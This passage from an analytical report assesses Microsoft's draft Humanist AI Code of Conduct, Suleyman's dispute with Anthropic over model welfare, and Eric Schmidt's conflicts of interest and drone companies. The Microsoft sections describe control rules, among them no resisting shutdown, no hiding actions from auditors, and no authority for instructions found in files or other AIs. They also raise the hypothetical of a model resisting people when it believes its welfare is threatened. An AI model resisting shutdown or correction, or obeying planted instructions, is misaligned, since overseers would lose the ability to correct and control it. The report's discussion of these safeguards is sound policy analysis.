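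Very little outside Microsoft would hold the company to any of this, because a blog post and an interview aren't contracts. Microsoft itself would decide whether a system might escape human control. It does have a written procedure for dangerous models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), under which it tests for "tracked high-risk capabilities", meaning ones that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft consults outside experts when looking for new risks, but judges their severity and likelihood itself.

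### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft published a much more detailed set of promises on 14 September 2026, in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the MAI models. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, says Microsoft had been working on the draft for five to six months. The code was therefore not a response to events at Anthropic in the days before, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out a plan to slow AI development.

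Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence. It also sets red lines that neither business customers nor users could override. The models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, make malicious deepfakes or deceive people to escape oversight. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft also bans violent or sexually explicit content.

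Bas Hennis, whose firm sells advice on AI governance, read the draft closely for companies that might buy the models. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, finds the clauses on human control unusually specific:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It may not hide information, or the record of its actions, from human auditors.
- When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping point and can't carry on past that without new permission.
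- It should use no more access to a computer system than the task requires.
- Instructions that it finds in a file, on a website or in a message from another AI carry no authority by default.

Gibson notes that a model can't get around these limits by delegating. Any AI system it hands work to must accept limits at least as strict and obey an order to shut down.

The draft also requires a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully break the code. If a customer asked a model to repair a website overnight, and it could finish only by using an administrator's password it had come across in a file, the draft would presumably require it to leave the website broken and report that it failed. This rule addresses a real problem, because AI systems can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. It would also irritate customers, who would sometimes pay for work and not get it.

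Microsoft published the text as a draft and said it was not yet using it to train its models. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027. So Suleyman had released the seven models from the Build conference before his group finished writing down how such models should behave.

The code is also narrow. Hennis points out that it covers only the MAI models and excludes other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so someone using a Microsoft product may get an answer from a model the code doesn't cover. The draft describes itself as a "north star", not a guarantee of how the models perform today, and it leaves contracts and legal duties unchanged. Hennis advises buyers to treat it as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, since they can't rely on it as a safeguard.

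Still, the draft is specific enough that outsiders could tell if Microsoft broke it. A tester can check whether a model continues past its stopping point or hides what it did. That makes the draft a better commitment than "humanist superintelligence", which is vague enough to describe almost any product.

### Disclosure, and the promise to stop

On the day the code came out, Suleyman told Herrera that leading laboratories should coordinate on safety, which to him "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". This is close to the second step in *The Coming Wave*, which calls for outside audits. But he declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had just hinted at.

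Amodei had gone further that weekend by committing Anthropic to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman replied that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years, but that someone still had to find a neutral third party, decide what the evaluators would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

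These points are fair, but odd coming from Suleyman. He had recommended audits in a book three years earlier, and at DeepMind he had invited nine outsiders to scrutinize the health business without waiting for anyone to solve these problems. That panel had too little power, which is a reason to design a stronger one.

Microsoft has made some moves in this direction. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, which the company says will expand research into priority risks. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) The alliance is useful, but it isn't the same as letting outsiders audit the most powerful models before release and publish what they find.

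In an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026, Suleyman repeated his promise to stop. Asked how companies should keep AI aligned with human well-being, he said that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In that case, he added, "we should stop entirely". International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reports that he was urging companies in general to do this, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published statements on safety and human oversight.

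Suleyman deserves credit for consistency, since he told Bloomberg much the same thing a year earlier, before the alarm of September 2026 made such statements common. But the promise requires no sacrifice from Microsoft until someone there concludes that a valuable model can't be aligned. The people best placed to reach that conclusion work for Suleyman, and he has a strong incentive to believe that more work will fix the problem. An outside evaluator with the power to publish would make the promise much more believable.

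### The quarrel with Anthropic

Two days after releasing the code, Suleyman criticized Anthropic in an essay titled "A warning about 'model welfare'". *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a constitution that discusses whether Claude might be conscious or have moral status, and Suleyman says Claude then repeats these ideas persuasively in the first person. He calls the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors", because Claude's answers reflect Anthropic's assumptions and are not evidence of any inner life. He warns that an AI that thinks its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control.

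He made the same case elsewhere. The day after the essay appeared, he was a guest on the technology podcast *Decoder*. In *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, Patel introduced the episode as being about which dangers of AI are real. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a December interview in which Suleyman said that keeping AI under control would become "much, much more difficult" if models consulted their own feelings before acting.

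One of the argument's two independent claims is that machines can't suffer. In the December interview, Suleyman said that suffering requires "a biologically instantiated pain network". His interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, mentioned research showing that models can form internal patterns that work somewhat like pain, and Suleyman replied that these patterns have no counterpart in biology. That is true by definition of any computer. If he assumes that only living tissue can suffer, no experiment on a model could change his mind, and that assumption is what people disagree about.

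His other claim, about control, is stronger because it could be right whether or not machines suffer. A model that wrongly believed people were mistreating it might still resist them. Researchers could test this by, for example, training two versions of a model, one with the welfare passages and one without, and comparing how each responds to a shutdown order. Until someone does that, the worry is reasonable but has little direct evidence behind it.

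Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. Its *Exploring model welfare* describes a research program to investigate the question and cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who consider AI consciousness a near-term possibility. They argue that models with consciousness and a high degree of agency might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic has since added welfare assessments to its major releases. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI welfare question*, recent assessments describe a model switching back and forth between conflicting answers, which might reflect inner conflict. Anthropic calls that interpretation highly uncertain.

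Some of Suleyman's evidence is good. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Claude's constitution as encouraging Claude to think of its values "as its own" and stating that Anthropic "genuinely cares about Claude's well-being". A model trained on such sentences will probably repeat them, so its statements about its own feelings are weak evidence that it has any. But this is compatible with Anthropic's view that nobody knows whether Claude has feelings.

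Suleyman is less fair about other details. He said that Anthropic lets Claude leave a conversation if it "feels like it's getting offended or upset". Lichtenberg checked this against Anthropic's own description, which limits the feature to rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive users. Someone who reads only Suleyman's criticisms also might not realize that Anthropic shares his main concern. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, and safety includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

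The two companies' documents are more alike than the quarrel suggests. Under Microsoft's draft, a model refuses a customer whose request would break the code. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may also refuse Anthropic, as a "conscientious objector". Suleyman dislikes that phrase, calling it "a deeply loaded historical and legal description". There is a real disagreement about whether a model should ever refuse its maker on grounds of conscience, but refusing to help is much less dangerous than resisting shutdown.

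### Whose interests does the criticism serve?

Anthropic is Microsoft's competitor, its supplier and one of its investments. Constantin reports that in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models. The obvious way to do that is to replace Anthropic's models with the ones Suleyman's own group builds, which would be easier if companies came to think of Anthropic's model Claude as hard to control.

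However, damaging Claude's reputation could cost Microsoft money. In November 2025 the company agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. The cost would fall on Microsoft as a whole, while the benefit would go largely to the division Suleyman runs, so criticizing Claude is not necessarily against his own interest. The net effect on Microsoft is hard to work out, and anyone who calls his motive obvious should say which of these interests they mean.

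He also held this view before the quarrel. In an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI", quoted in Willison (2025), Suleyman argues that AI should present itself only as AI and not claim to have feelings, because such claims trigger people's empathy. Microsoft already competed with Anthropic then, so its interests could have influenced him from the start. But he wrote the essay before the investment, and ten months before he talked about eliminating the payments, so he doesn't seem to have invented the argument for the occasion.

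This position also has some commercial cost. People can grow attached to a chatbot that seems to have feelings and keep coming back to it. Suleyman knew this market from Pi, his chatbot at Inflection. A chatbot that avoids triggering empathy will probably be less addictive, but Microsoft makes much of its money from businesses, so it has less to lose than a company that depends on companion chatbots.

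Suleyman does agree with Anthropic on some points. In November 2026 Amodei insisted that AI must answer to democracy and not take away human free will, and accused rival chief executives of offering slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him.

### A few months behind the frontier

Suleyman expects the technology he warns about very soon. In the December interview he predicted that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". In February he had made a bolder prediction, telling the *Financial Times* that most work done at a computer would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. He also said in December that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system".

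Suleyman then said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or perhaps three months behind the "absolute frontier". If so, a leading AI developer has chosen to go slower, which sounds like something *The Coming Wave* would recommend.

But the reason he gave was that "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high". Following a few months behind others is often cheaper, since they make the expensive mistakes first. Microsoft might have been behind anyway, because its agreement with OpenAI had kept it out of this research until November 2025. At the Build conference, Suleyman had also announced his new models as part of an effort to "keep developers building at the absolute frontier". People don't usually describe holding back that way, though he may have meant that Microsoft offers developers the best models from every company.

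A delay that short wouldn't make much difference to safety. If other companies reached human-level performance in January 2028, Microsoft would do so by April. A few months could be useful, though, if Microsoft spent them learning from other companies' accidents. Suleyman said in the same interview that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters".

The cost of Suleyman's program is hard to estimate because Microsoft doesn't appear to publish what it spends on his models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in January 2025 that the company was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers that financial year, but the figure is old and also covers computing for customers and for other companies' models. Microsoft also doesn't appear to publish what share of its AI research money goes to safety. That share would be especially relevant because Suleyman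 asks companies, as the first step of his plan, to spend a minimum share on safety.

### The ten steps, one by one

Suleyman runs one division of Microsoft, and several of his ten steps need governments to act, so he can't reasonably be expected to have completed them. The marks below are for what he and Microsoft have publicly done since March 2024. "Can't tell" means there isn't enough public evidence either way.

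| Step in *The Coming Wave* | Evidence at Microsoft | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technical safety | Draft code tells models to accept shutdown, but only from 2027; share of research money spent on safety unknown | Partly done |
| 2. Audits | Alliance with 18 universities; Suleyman calls for disclosure to third parties but has announced no permanent outside evaluators | Partly done |
| 3. Choke points | Suleyman called a cap on computing power "a big limitation" and started a superintelligence team as it ended | Contradicted |
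| 4. Makers | He is building, as the book urges, but released models before finishing the code meant to control them | Partly done |
| 5. Businesses | Microsoft is still an ordinary corporation, with no social purpose in its charter | Not done |
| 6. Governments | Mostly a task for states | Can't tell |
| 7. Alliances | He called for laboratories to coordinate but wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a pact | Can't tell |
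| 8. Culture | Microsoft reports on how it governs AI; how openly it shares its own failures is unclear | Can't tell |
| 9. Movements | Public consultation on the code; essays and interviews | Partly done |
| 10. Coherence | The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts | Not done |

The third mark is the harshest and needs some defense. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited Microsoft in roughly the way the book proposed to limit the whole industry by restricting chips. OpenAI presumably wanted the limit for commercial reasons, and the limit didn't slow OpenAI itself. Suleyman could consistently say that he supports limits for everyone and that a limit on Microsoft alone was pointless. But he has led the effort to build what the limit prevented, and he isn't known to have proposed another limit in its place.

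Suleyman probably had no choice on the fifth step. He couldn't turn Microsoft into a public benefit corporation, and after his experience at Google he had good reason to expect a refusal. He might have sought something smaller, such as outside trustees with a veto over the release of the MAI models. If he did, neither he nor Microsoft has made it public.

The ninth step is about public pressure on the people who build AI, and Suleyman has helped to keep the subject in the news. He also discussed the future of AI with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a video on a Microsoft-branded website. A debate hosted by a company is unlikely to put much pressure on it. The consultation is more promising, because critics can compare the revised code with the draft and see whether Microsoft listened.

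### What has Microsoft paid?

An insincere author can also give interviews, so such signs of sincerity matter less than whether Microsoft gave anything up by taking any of these steps. The clearest possible example is its lag behind the most advanced AI models. If Microsoft could have released stronger models sooner and chose not to, it gave up speed and perhaps some customers. But Suleyman says the lag saves money, so an executive with no interest in safety might have made the same choice.

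Microsoft has spent some money on audits and safety research, since it needs people to run the university alliance and test the models. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the sum is large, but it would have to be enormous to strain the finances of a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Suleyman can't easily blame competition for the lack of permanent outside evaluators, because Anthropic faces the same competition and has promised them.

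The code could cost Microsoft business from 2027, when models that follow it would start refusing or abandoning work that customers want. Its ban on sexually explicit material also gives up a market that other companies may be willing to serve. These are the most convincing commitments Suleyman has made at Microsoft, because a company that didn't mean them would have little reason to write them down so precisely.

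But Microsoft probably loses less money by keeping them because other companies' models are exempt. A business that finds an MAI model too cautious can switch to another company's model that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft may still receive part of what the business pays.

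## Did Schmidt's advice to government serve his investments?

The dispute over Eric Schmidt is mostly about public money. From 2016 to 2021 he chaired two bodies that advised the US government on technology. During those years he and his venture funds invested in dozens of AI companies, some of which sold to the government. Critics say he shaped policy to benefit his own holdings. To prove it, they would need to show that his advice changed what the government did and that he benefited financially from the change.

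### Schmidt's three posts

In 2016 Ash Carter, the defense secretary, asked Schmidt to chair the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on new technology. Schmidt at first refused because he had no military expertise, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022). After accepting, he toured more than 100 military bases. At an air base in Qatar, the Pentagon was scheduling refueling flights on whiteboards, and he recommended software instead.

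Schmidt was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2017. Roma Laster, the official who policed conflicts of interest on the board, complained that he had asked a Pentagon briefer which cloud provider a project used. When told it was Amazon, he reportedly asked whether they had considered another provider. Laster feared he was hinting at Google. That same year Google won work on Project Maven, the drone-footage contract that Suleyman opposed from inside the company. Schmidt has said he wasn't involved in the Pentagon's choice, and Northrop writes that there is no evidence Google got preferential treatment because of him. One question to a briefer is weak evidence of favoritism, but it shows the risk of having the chairman of a company that wants Pentagon contracts advise the Pentagon on technology.

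Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman while he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet. The commission met in private for its first year, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release its records, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings. The commission approved its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

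Schmidt kept much of the commission's staff together by founding SCSP, which is funded by a nonprofit his family runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. SCSP hired at least a dozen of them, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. It continues the commission's work as a private organization, so the federal rules on open meetings and conflicts of interest no longer apply. In June 2025 it held an AI exposition in Washington where military leaders and procurement experts shared the program with companies such as OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington*, wrote that the event "served up his worldview", in which AI, business and national defense belong together.

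Schmidt has been frank about the value of such connections. In 2023 he told an audience on Capitol Hill that people who leave the commission for government jobs "are your emissaries". He compared this to business, where if you can "put your person in the company, they're likely to buy from you". Warren (2023), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the Pentagon, quotes the remark as an example of influence-peddling. He may only have meant that former staff help to promote the commission's ideas. Even so, the comparison was careless, because his companies had products to sell to the government.

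### What did NSCAI ask for, and what did it get?

The commission's final report runs to 756 pages and mentions China more than 600 times. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and asked for large sums to prevent it. According to VentureBeat, it called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment". Federal Budget IQ (2021) lists $15 billion in grants for making chips among the commission's budget requests. According to a Wired article that the trade group CompTIA excerpted, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to build an AI platform on services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and to automate its paperwork with "commercial AI solutions".

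| What NSCAI asked for | What the government did | Who could profit | Schmidt's known connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-defense AI research funding of $2 billion in 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026 | President Biden requested $1.7 billion for 2022 | Universities, laboratories, companies with research contracts | AI start-ups backed by his funds |
| Grants and a tax credit for making chips | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion and a 25% tax credit | Chip makers and their suppliers | Chip shares owned by a family foundation and an investment firm |
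| Shared computing power for AI researchers | The 2021 defense act set up a task force to plan it | Universities; cloud companies | Alphabet shares |
| More commercial AI and cloud computing at the Pentagon | Congress authorized more money for the Pentagon's AI office | Cloud and defense software companies | Alphabet shares; Rebellion Defense |

NSCAI's *The Final Report* came with draft laws and executive orders. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 defense act. According to MeriTalk, one of them was to have the Pentagon's AI center report directly to the defense secretary.

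Estimates of the total vary. Northrop counts 54 pieces of legislation by June 2022, while The Batch gives more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. The larger figure can't refer to separate laws, because the defense act Biden signed that December was only the 81st law of that Congress. It probably counts bills or individual provisions. Schmidt claimed that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

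But the commission's largest spending proposal for AI research, $62 billion over five years for work outside defense, mostly failed. Biden's request for the first year was close to the target, but funding in later years appears to have fallen far short. Much of the money would have gone to universities and government laboratories anyway.

Not everything in the report favored AI companies, but a company that sells AI to the Pentagon could have comfortably accepted all of it. The commission called for risk assessments of the government's AI systems and an independent auditor, and warned that consolidation in the AI industry was stifling competition. But EPIC objected that the commission proposed no binding limits on how the government could use AI. The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that China and Russia would ignore one.

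### What was he investing in?

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. He made the first, in the freight logistics company Beacon, five months after his appointment. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. A year later Bloomberg counted at least 57 AI companies backed by his venture funds or by funds in which he had a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. Both counts include companies in which he may have held only a small stake, through a fund that someone else managed.

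Two of the companies are more important than the rest because they won federal contracts while Schmidt was chairman. One was the military software company Rebellion Defense, which his firm Innovation Endeavors had backed. In 2020 the Air Force chose it as one of several companies that could compete for work on a battlefield data system. The contract had a ceiling of $950 million, which critics often quote as its value, but nobody can tell from that figure what Rebellion earned. The other, Duality Technologies, works on encryption. The Revolving Door Project reports that Innovation Endeavors and a partner invested $16 million in Duality, which then won a $14.5 million contract from the Pentagon's research agency.

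The final report is unlikely to have helped Rebellion win its contract, since the Air Force chose the company the year before. More plausibly, Schmidt benefited from spending five years hearing from senior officials about what the armed forces lacked, which would help anyone decide which defense start-ups to back. His name may also have helped the companies gain access to officials. But there is no public evidence that he passed on anything confidential or asked anyone to hire Rebellion or Duality.

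Schmidt's most valuable known holding in the field was still Alphabet. Northrop valued his stake at about $5.3 billion in 2022, while The Nation's estimate implied nearly $20 billion. The lower figure looks more plausible, since Forbes put his entire fortune at $23.5 billion in 2021. But the commission's advice could hardly have changed the value of a company as big as Alphabet. Its revenue was about $258 billion in 2021, so an extra $1 billion a year in government business would have raised it by less than half a percent. A small company like Duality had much more to gain from a single contract.

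### What did the ethics rules require?

As chairman, Schmidt was a special government employee, a category for outside experts who work for the government at most 130 days a year. They may keep their jobs and investments, but they must tell ethics officials what they own and stay out of matters that could affect it.

The public usually doesn't see those disclosures. On the standard confidential form, officials list their assets, sources of income, debts and outside positions, but not what the assets are worth. EPIC (2021) learned from records it obtained in its lawsuit that Schmidt's form was 38 pages long, while such forms usually run to a dozen at most. The government withheld all 38 pages, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). The length isn't suspicious, since an honest billionaire with many investments would also file a long form. But because the form was secret, outsiders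 couldn't compare his holdings with his recommendations while Congress was acting on them. For example, he had told the government about Beacon, but its connection to his official work became public only in 2022.

A criminal law bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. The law also covers the financial interests of a spouse and of any organization the employee serves as an officer or trustee, which can include a family foundation. Someone with a conflict has to stay out of the matter completely, including drafting, advising and voting. Violations can carry up to five years in prison. However, the official who appoints an advisory committee member can waive the rule in writing if the government's need for that person outweighs the conflict.

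Whether this law applies depends largely on what counts as a "particular matter". Contracts count, and so do safety standards for trucks, because they affect one identifiable industry, but a change in how all taxpayers calculate depreciation doesn't. Advice to spend $32 billion a year on AI research in every field is probably too broad to count, so Schmidt could probably give it while investing in 50 AI companies without breaking this law. Advice to give grants only to chip makers is more likely to count. CNBC's finding that he broke no rules is therefore only modestly reassuring, because the rules were written for narrower decisions than the ones he was advising on.

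Two other commissioners were more careful, at least in public. Andrew Moore, who ran Google's cloud AI business, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, abstained from the chapters on the foundations of military AI and on AI innovation because of perceived conflicts of interest. Horvitz told Defense One (*US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021) that he had stayed out of recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. VentureBeat's account of the vote mentions no abstention by Schmidt. If he took part in those chapters, it is hard to see why a Google executive should have stepped aside when a former chairman with billions of dollars in Google stock did not.

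In a December 2022 letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, Warren (2022) asked ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waivers and whether anyone had advised him to sell Beacon or recuse himself. She requested answers by 17 January 2023, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any.

The Pentagon did answer Warren the following July about advisers at a different office, the Office of Strategic Capital, two of whom worked for outside consulting and investment firms. It said their duties didn't include matters affecting private companies' finances, so they needed no waivers and didn't have to sell anything. Warren objected that they could help set the criteria for choosing which companies got money. If officials viewed NSCAI's work just as narrowly, they would have had little reason to ask Schmidt to step aside from any of it.

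### Chips and electricity

The best-documented example of Schmidt's influence is the CHIPS and Science Act. *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, published in 2023 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, traces his part in it from the beginning. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in 2019 that he had "received input" from Schmidt on an early proposal. Schmidt signed letters to Biden and congressional leaders supporting the legislation, and after the Senate passed a version in 2021, he said that NSCAI had "played a big role". In July 2022 he wrote to *The Wall Street Journal* calling the bill "vital", without mentioning his financial interest in it.

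The group found that the Schmidt Family Foundation owned shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia, Micron and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An investment firm Schmidt founded held nearly a million shares in another, Navitas. The government later awarded TSMC and Micron more than $6 billion each under the act. Anyone who still held shares in those two companies probably gained something.

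That doesn't make the shares a likely motive. A foundation's profits pay for its grants and can't simply go to its founder, and many ordinary investment funds own the same large companies. The act also passed during a worldwide chip shortage, with support from both parties, so Schmidt was promoting a policy that was already gaining support. His allies had set up a venture fund, America's Frontier Fund, hoping to attract government money. The fund told the Tech Transparency Project that it had neither applied for nor received any under the act. Schmidt's spokesperson responded that he had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties and "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

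Schmidt's letter to the newspaper, which did not mention the shares, is harder to excuse. No law required him to disclose them, but one sentence would have been enough to warn readers. He had made the same kind of omission in his 2021 newspaper essay.

Schmidt gave Congress advice about energy before he founded a company that could benefit from it. In April 2025 he told a House committee that the AI industry needed energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever". According to the Revolving Door Project, in 2026 he founded Bolt Data and Energy, which aims to build AI data centers and relieve the energy shortage holding them back. He may simply have seen a shortage and started a company to address it. But Congress can't judge his interests only by what he owns when he testifies.

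### The Chinese investments

Some of Schmidt's investments seem to contradict his warnings. In 2019, while NSCAI was describing Chinese AI as a strategic threat, a nonprofit he controls with his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) found the investment in tax filings. It reports that the Hillhouse fund's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI. In 2021, NSCAI's own report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when discussing competition with China.

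Hillhouse disputes part of this. A spokesperson told Quartz the portfolio contained no Chinese AI companies. When asked whether that was also true in 2019, the spokesperson at first didn't answer, then said it had never had exposure to "any pure AI companies". Alibaba is mainly a shopping business, so both accounts could be accurate. A separate Schmidt foundation owned shares in Alibaba and Tencent. Schmidt's spokesperson said an outside manager, not Schmidt or the foundation, had made those investment decisions.

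Critics present the fund as hypocrisy, which is fair if Schmidt knew about it. But it is evidence against the charge that he warned about China for profit, because those investments would probably have lost value if Washington had heeded him and cut Chinese AI companies off from American technology. The sum was also tiny compared with his Alphabet stock.

The emails about his trip to Beijing are more troubling. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropy, asked the commission's staff whom he might meet there about AI "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out", and the employee assigned tasks such as a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. The recipients' names are redacted. Special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on private business, so if commission staff did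 this work, someone may have broken the rule. The emails don't show whether staff did the work or what advice they gave. Schmidt Futures didn't respond to the Tech Transparency Project's request for comment.

On the trip, Schmidt met investors in Chinese AI, and Kissinger joined him at one event in Beijing. Schmidt told Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. That is milder than much of what he told Washington, though the commission also recommended regular high-level talks with China.

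### Could someone else have done the job?

Schmidt's defenders point to how Congress designed the commission. Cabinet secretaries and senior members of congressional committees from both parties chose its 15 members, and they clearly wanted people from industry. Besides Moore and Horvitz, they picked Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Steve Chien, a commissioner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Defense One that the country needed academia, small businesses, technology companies and traditional defense contractors. In 2018 much of the best AI research was happening inside companies, so a panel without people from industry might have given worse advice.

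People with no obvious stake also liked the commission's report. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, praised the commission's "very concrete, strategic plan" (Simonite 2021, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*). Several commissioners who worked at universities also approved the report, but they had spent two years working with Schmidt, so their opinion wasn't independent.

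Conflicts like his are common in Washington. An investigation carried by Taipei Times (2023) found that nine of the 12 members of a commission on nuclear strategy either had financial ties to contractors that stood to benefit or worked at think tanks with substantial funding from weapons makers. It is unfair to single Schmidt out when such conflicts are so common, but their being common is weak evidence that they are harmless.

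Schmidt's expertise explains why he owned AI investments when he took the job, but not why he and his funds made more than 50 new ones while he held it. He could have stopped investing in AI companies for three years, or let a trustee make the decisions without telling him, and still known just as much about AI. Given his fortune, this would have cost him little. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Northrop that he objected to so much federal AI policy being "in one person's hands who has a vested interest", not to the government taking advice from industry.

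Schmidt doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he continued. When Northrop asked about conflicts of interest, a spokesperson called him "a tireless advocate" for American competitiveness and said that his charitable work complied with all legal and ethical requirements. In his own written answers, he discussed China and told Northrop that the contest over technology platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives globally". He may well believe this. As Google's chief executive, he had argued for keeping the company in China, which also suited his business. Northrop dates his change of mind to the years after 2018, when he was chairing the commission.

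### How much of the commission is in *The Age of AI*?

*The Age of AI* came out about a month after NSCAI closed. Schmidt must have worked on it while he was chairman, so some overlap was inevitable. The book and the commission both treat the advance of AI as unstoppable and predict that it will change the balance of power between states. Both also recommend that rivals discuss the most dangerous uses. The commission wanted China and Russia to promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons on its own, and the book proposes that the major powers discuss which kinds of war they want to avoid.

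The commission's advice on spending matches the book more closely. Its case for funding chips and shared computing resembles the argument Whittaker and Suchman found in the book, that large technology companies' computing power is national infrastructure. Readers had more reason to discount that argument than any other part of the book, because Schmidt owned so much Alphabet stock.

The book's main warning, about depending on machines nobody understands, would not have helped Rebellion Defense. NSCAI wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and the intelligence agencies to automate many of their tasks fully by 2030. Officials who took the book's warning seriously would have bought AI more slowly.

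## Do Schmidt's weapons businesses conflict with his books?

Both of Schmidt's books discuss AI in war, and since 2023 he has run a business that makes AI-guided weapons, so readers can compare his business with his writing.

### What the books say about war

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry that if each side's AI systems react to the other's within seconds, a clash could escalate into a war before any leader understands what is happening. They distinguish "AI-enabled" weapons, which help people fight, from weapons that make lethal decisions on their own. They approve of the United States' declaration that it would use only the AI-enabled kind, but they doubt the distinction will be easy to maintain, because a system that learns can change after people have set limits on it.

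They want rival powers to talk regularly about the wars they hope to avoid and to find ways to give leaders more time in a crisis. They also want the leading AI powers to consider limiting the spread of military AI. *Genesis* takes a similar view. In an extract published in *Foreign Affairs*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect both soldiers and peacemakers to rely on AI, and argue that the responsible use of force still requires human judgment.

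Neither book calls for democracies to give up AI weapons while their rivals build them, so Schmidt doesn't contradict them just by selling such weapons. He would contradict them if he sold a weapon that selects whom to kill, or helped spread military AI with no agreed limits.

### One company with several names

Schmidt met Ukrainian officials in 2022 and quietly started the company as White Stork in 2023, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026). He renamed it Project Eagle in February 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026.

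A fourth name, Swift Beat, probably belonged to one legal entity in the group rather than a separate venture. Aeronaut lists Swift Beat LLC as one of several connected entities, along with Volya Robotics OÜ, and Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone* calls Perennial Autonomy the consolidated name. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the company was called Swift Beat when it agreed to supply Ukraine with drones in July 2025. But *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) notes that a NATO official was still discussing Project Eagle with the defense publisher Janes that November, so the two names were evidently in use at the same time.

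*The Age of AI* came out about two years before White Stork existed, so Schmidt can't have written it to sell White Stork's drones, though he already had a stake in Rebellion Defense. But when *Genesis* came out in November 2024, his interceptors had been shooting down Russian drones for months. A few weeks later, a Ukrainian test pilot was flying one of his attack drones against Russian positions.

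### How much do the drones do without a person?

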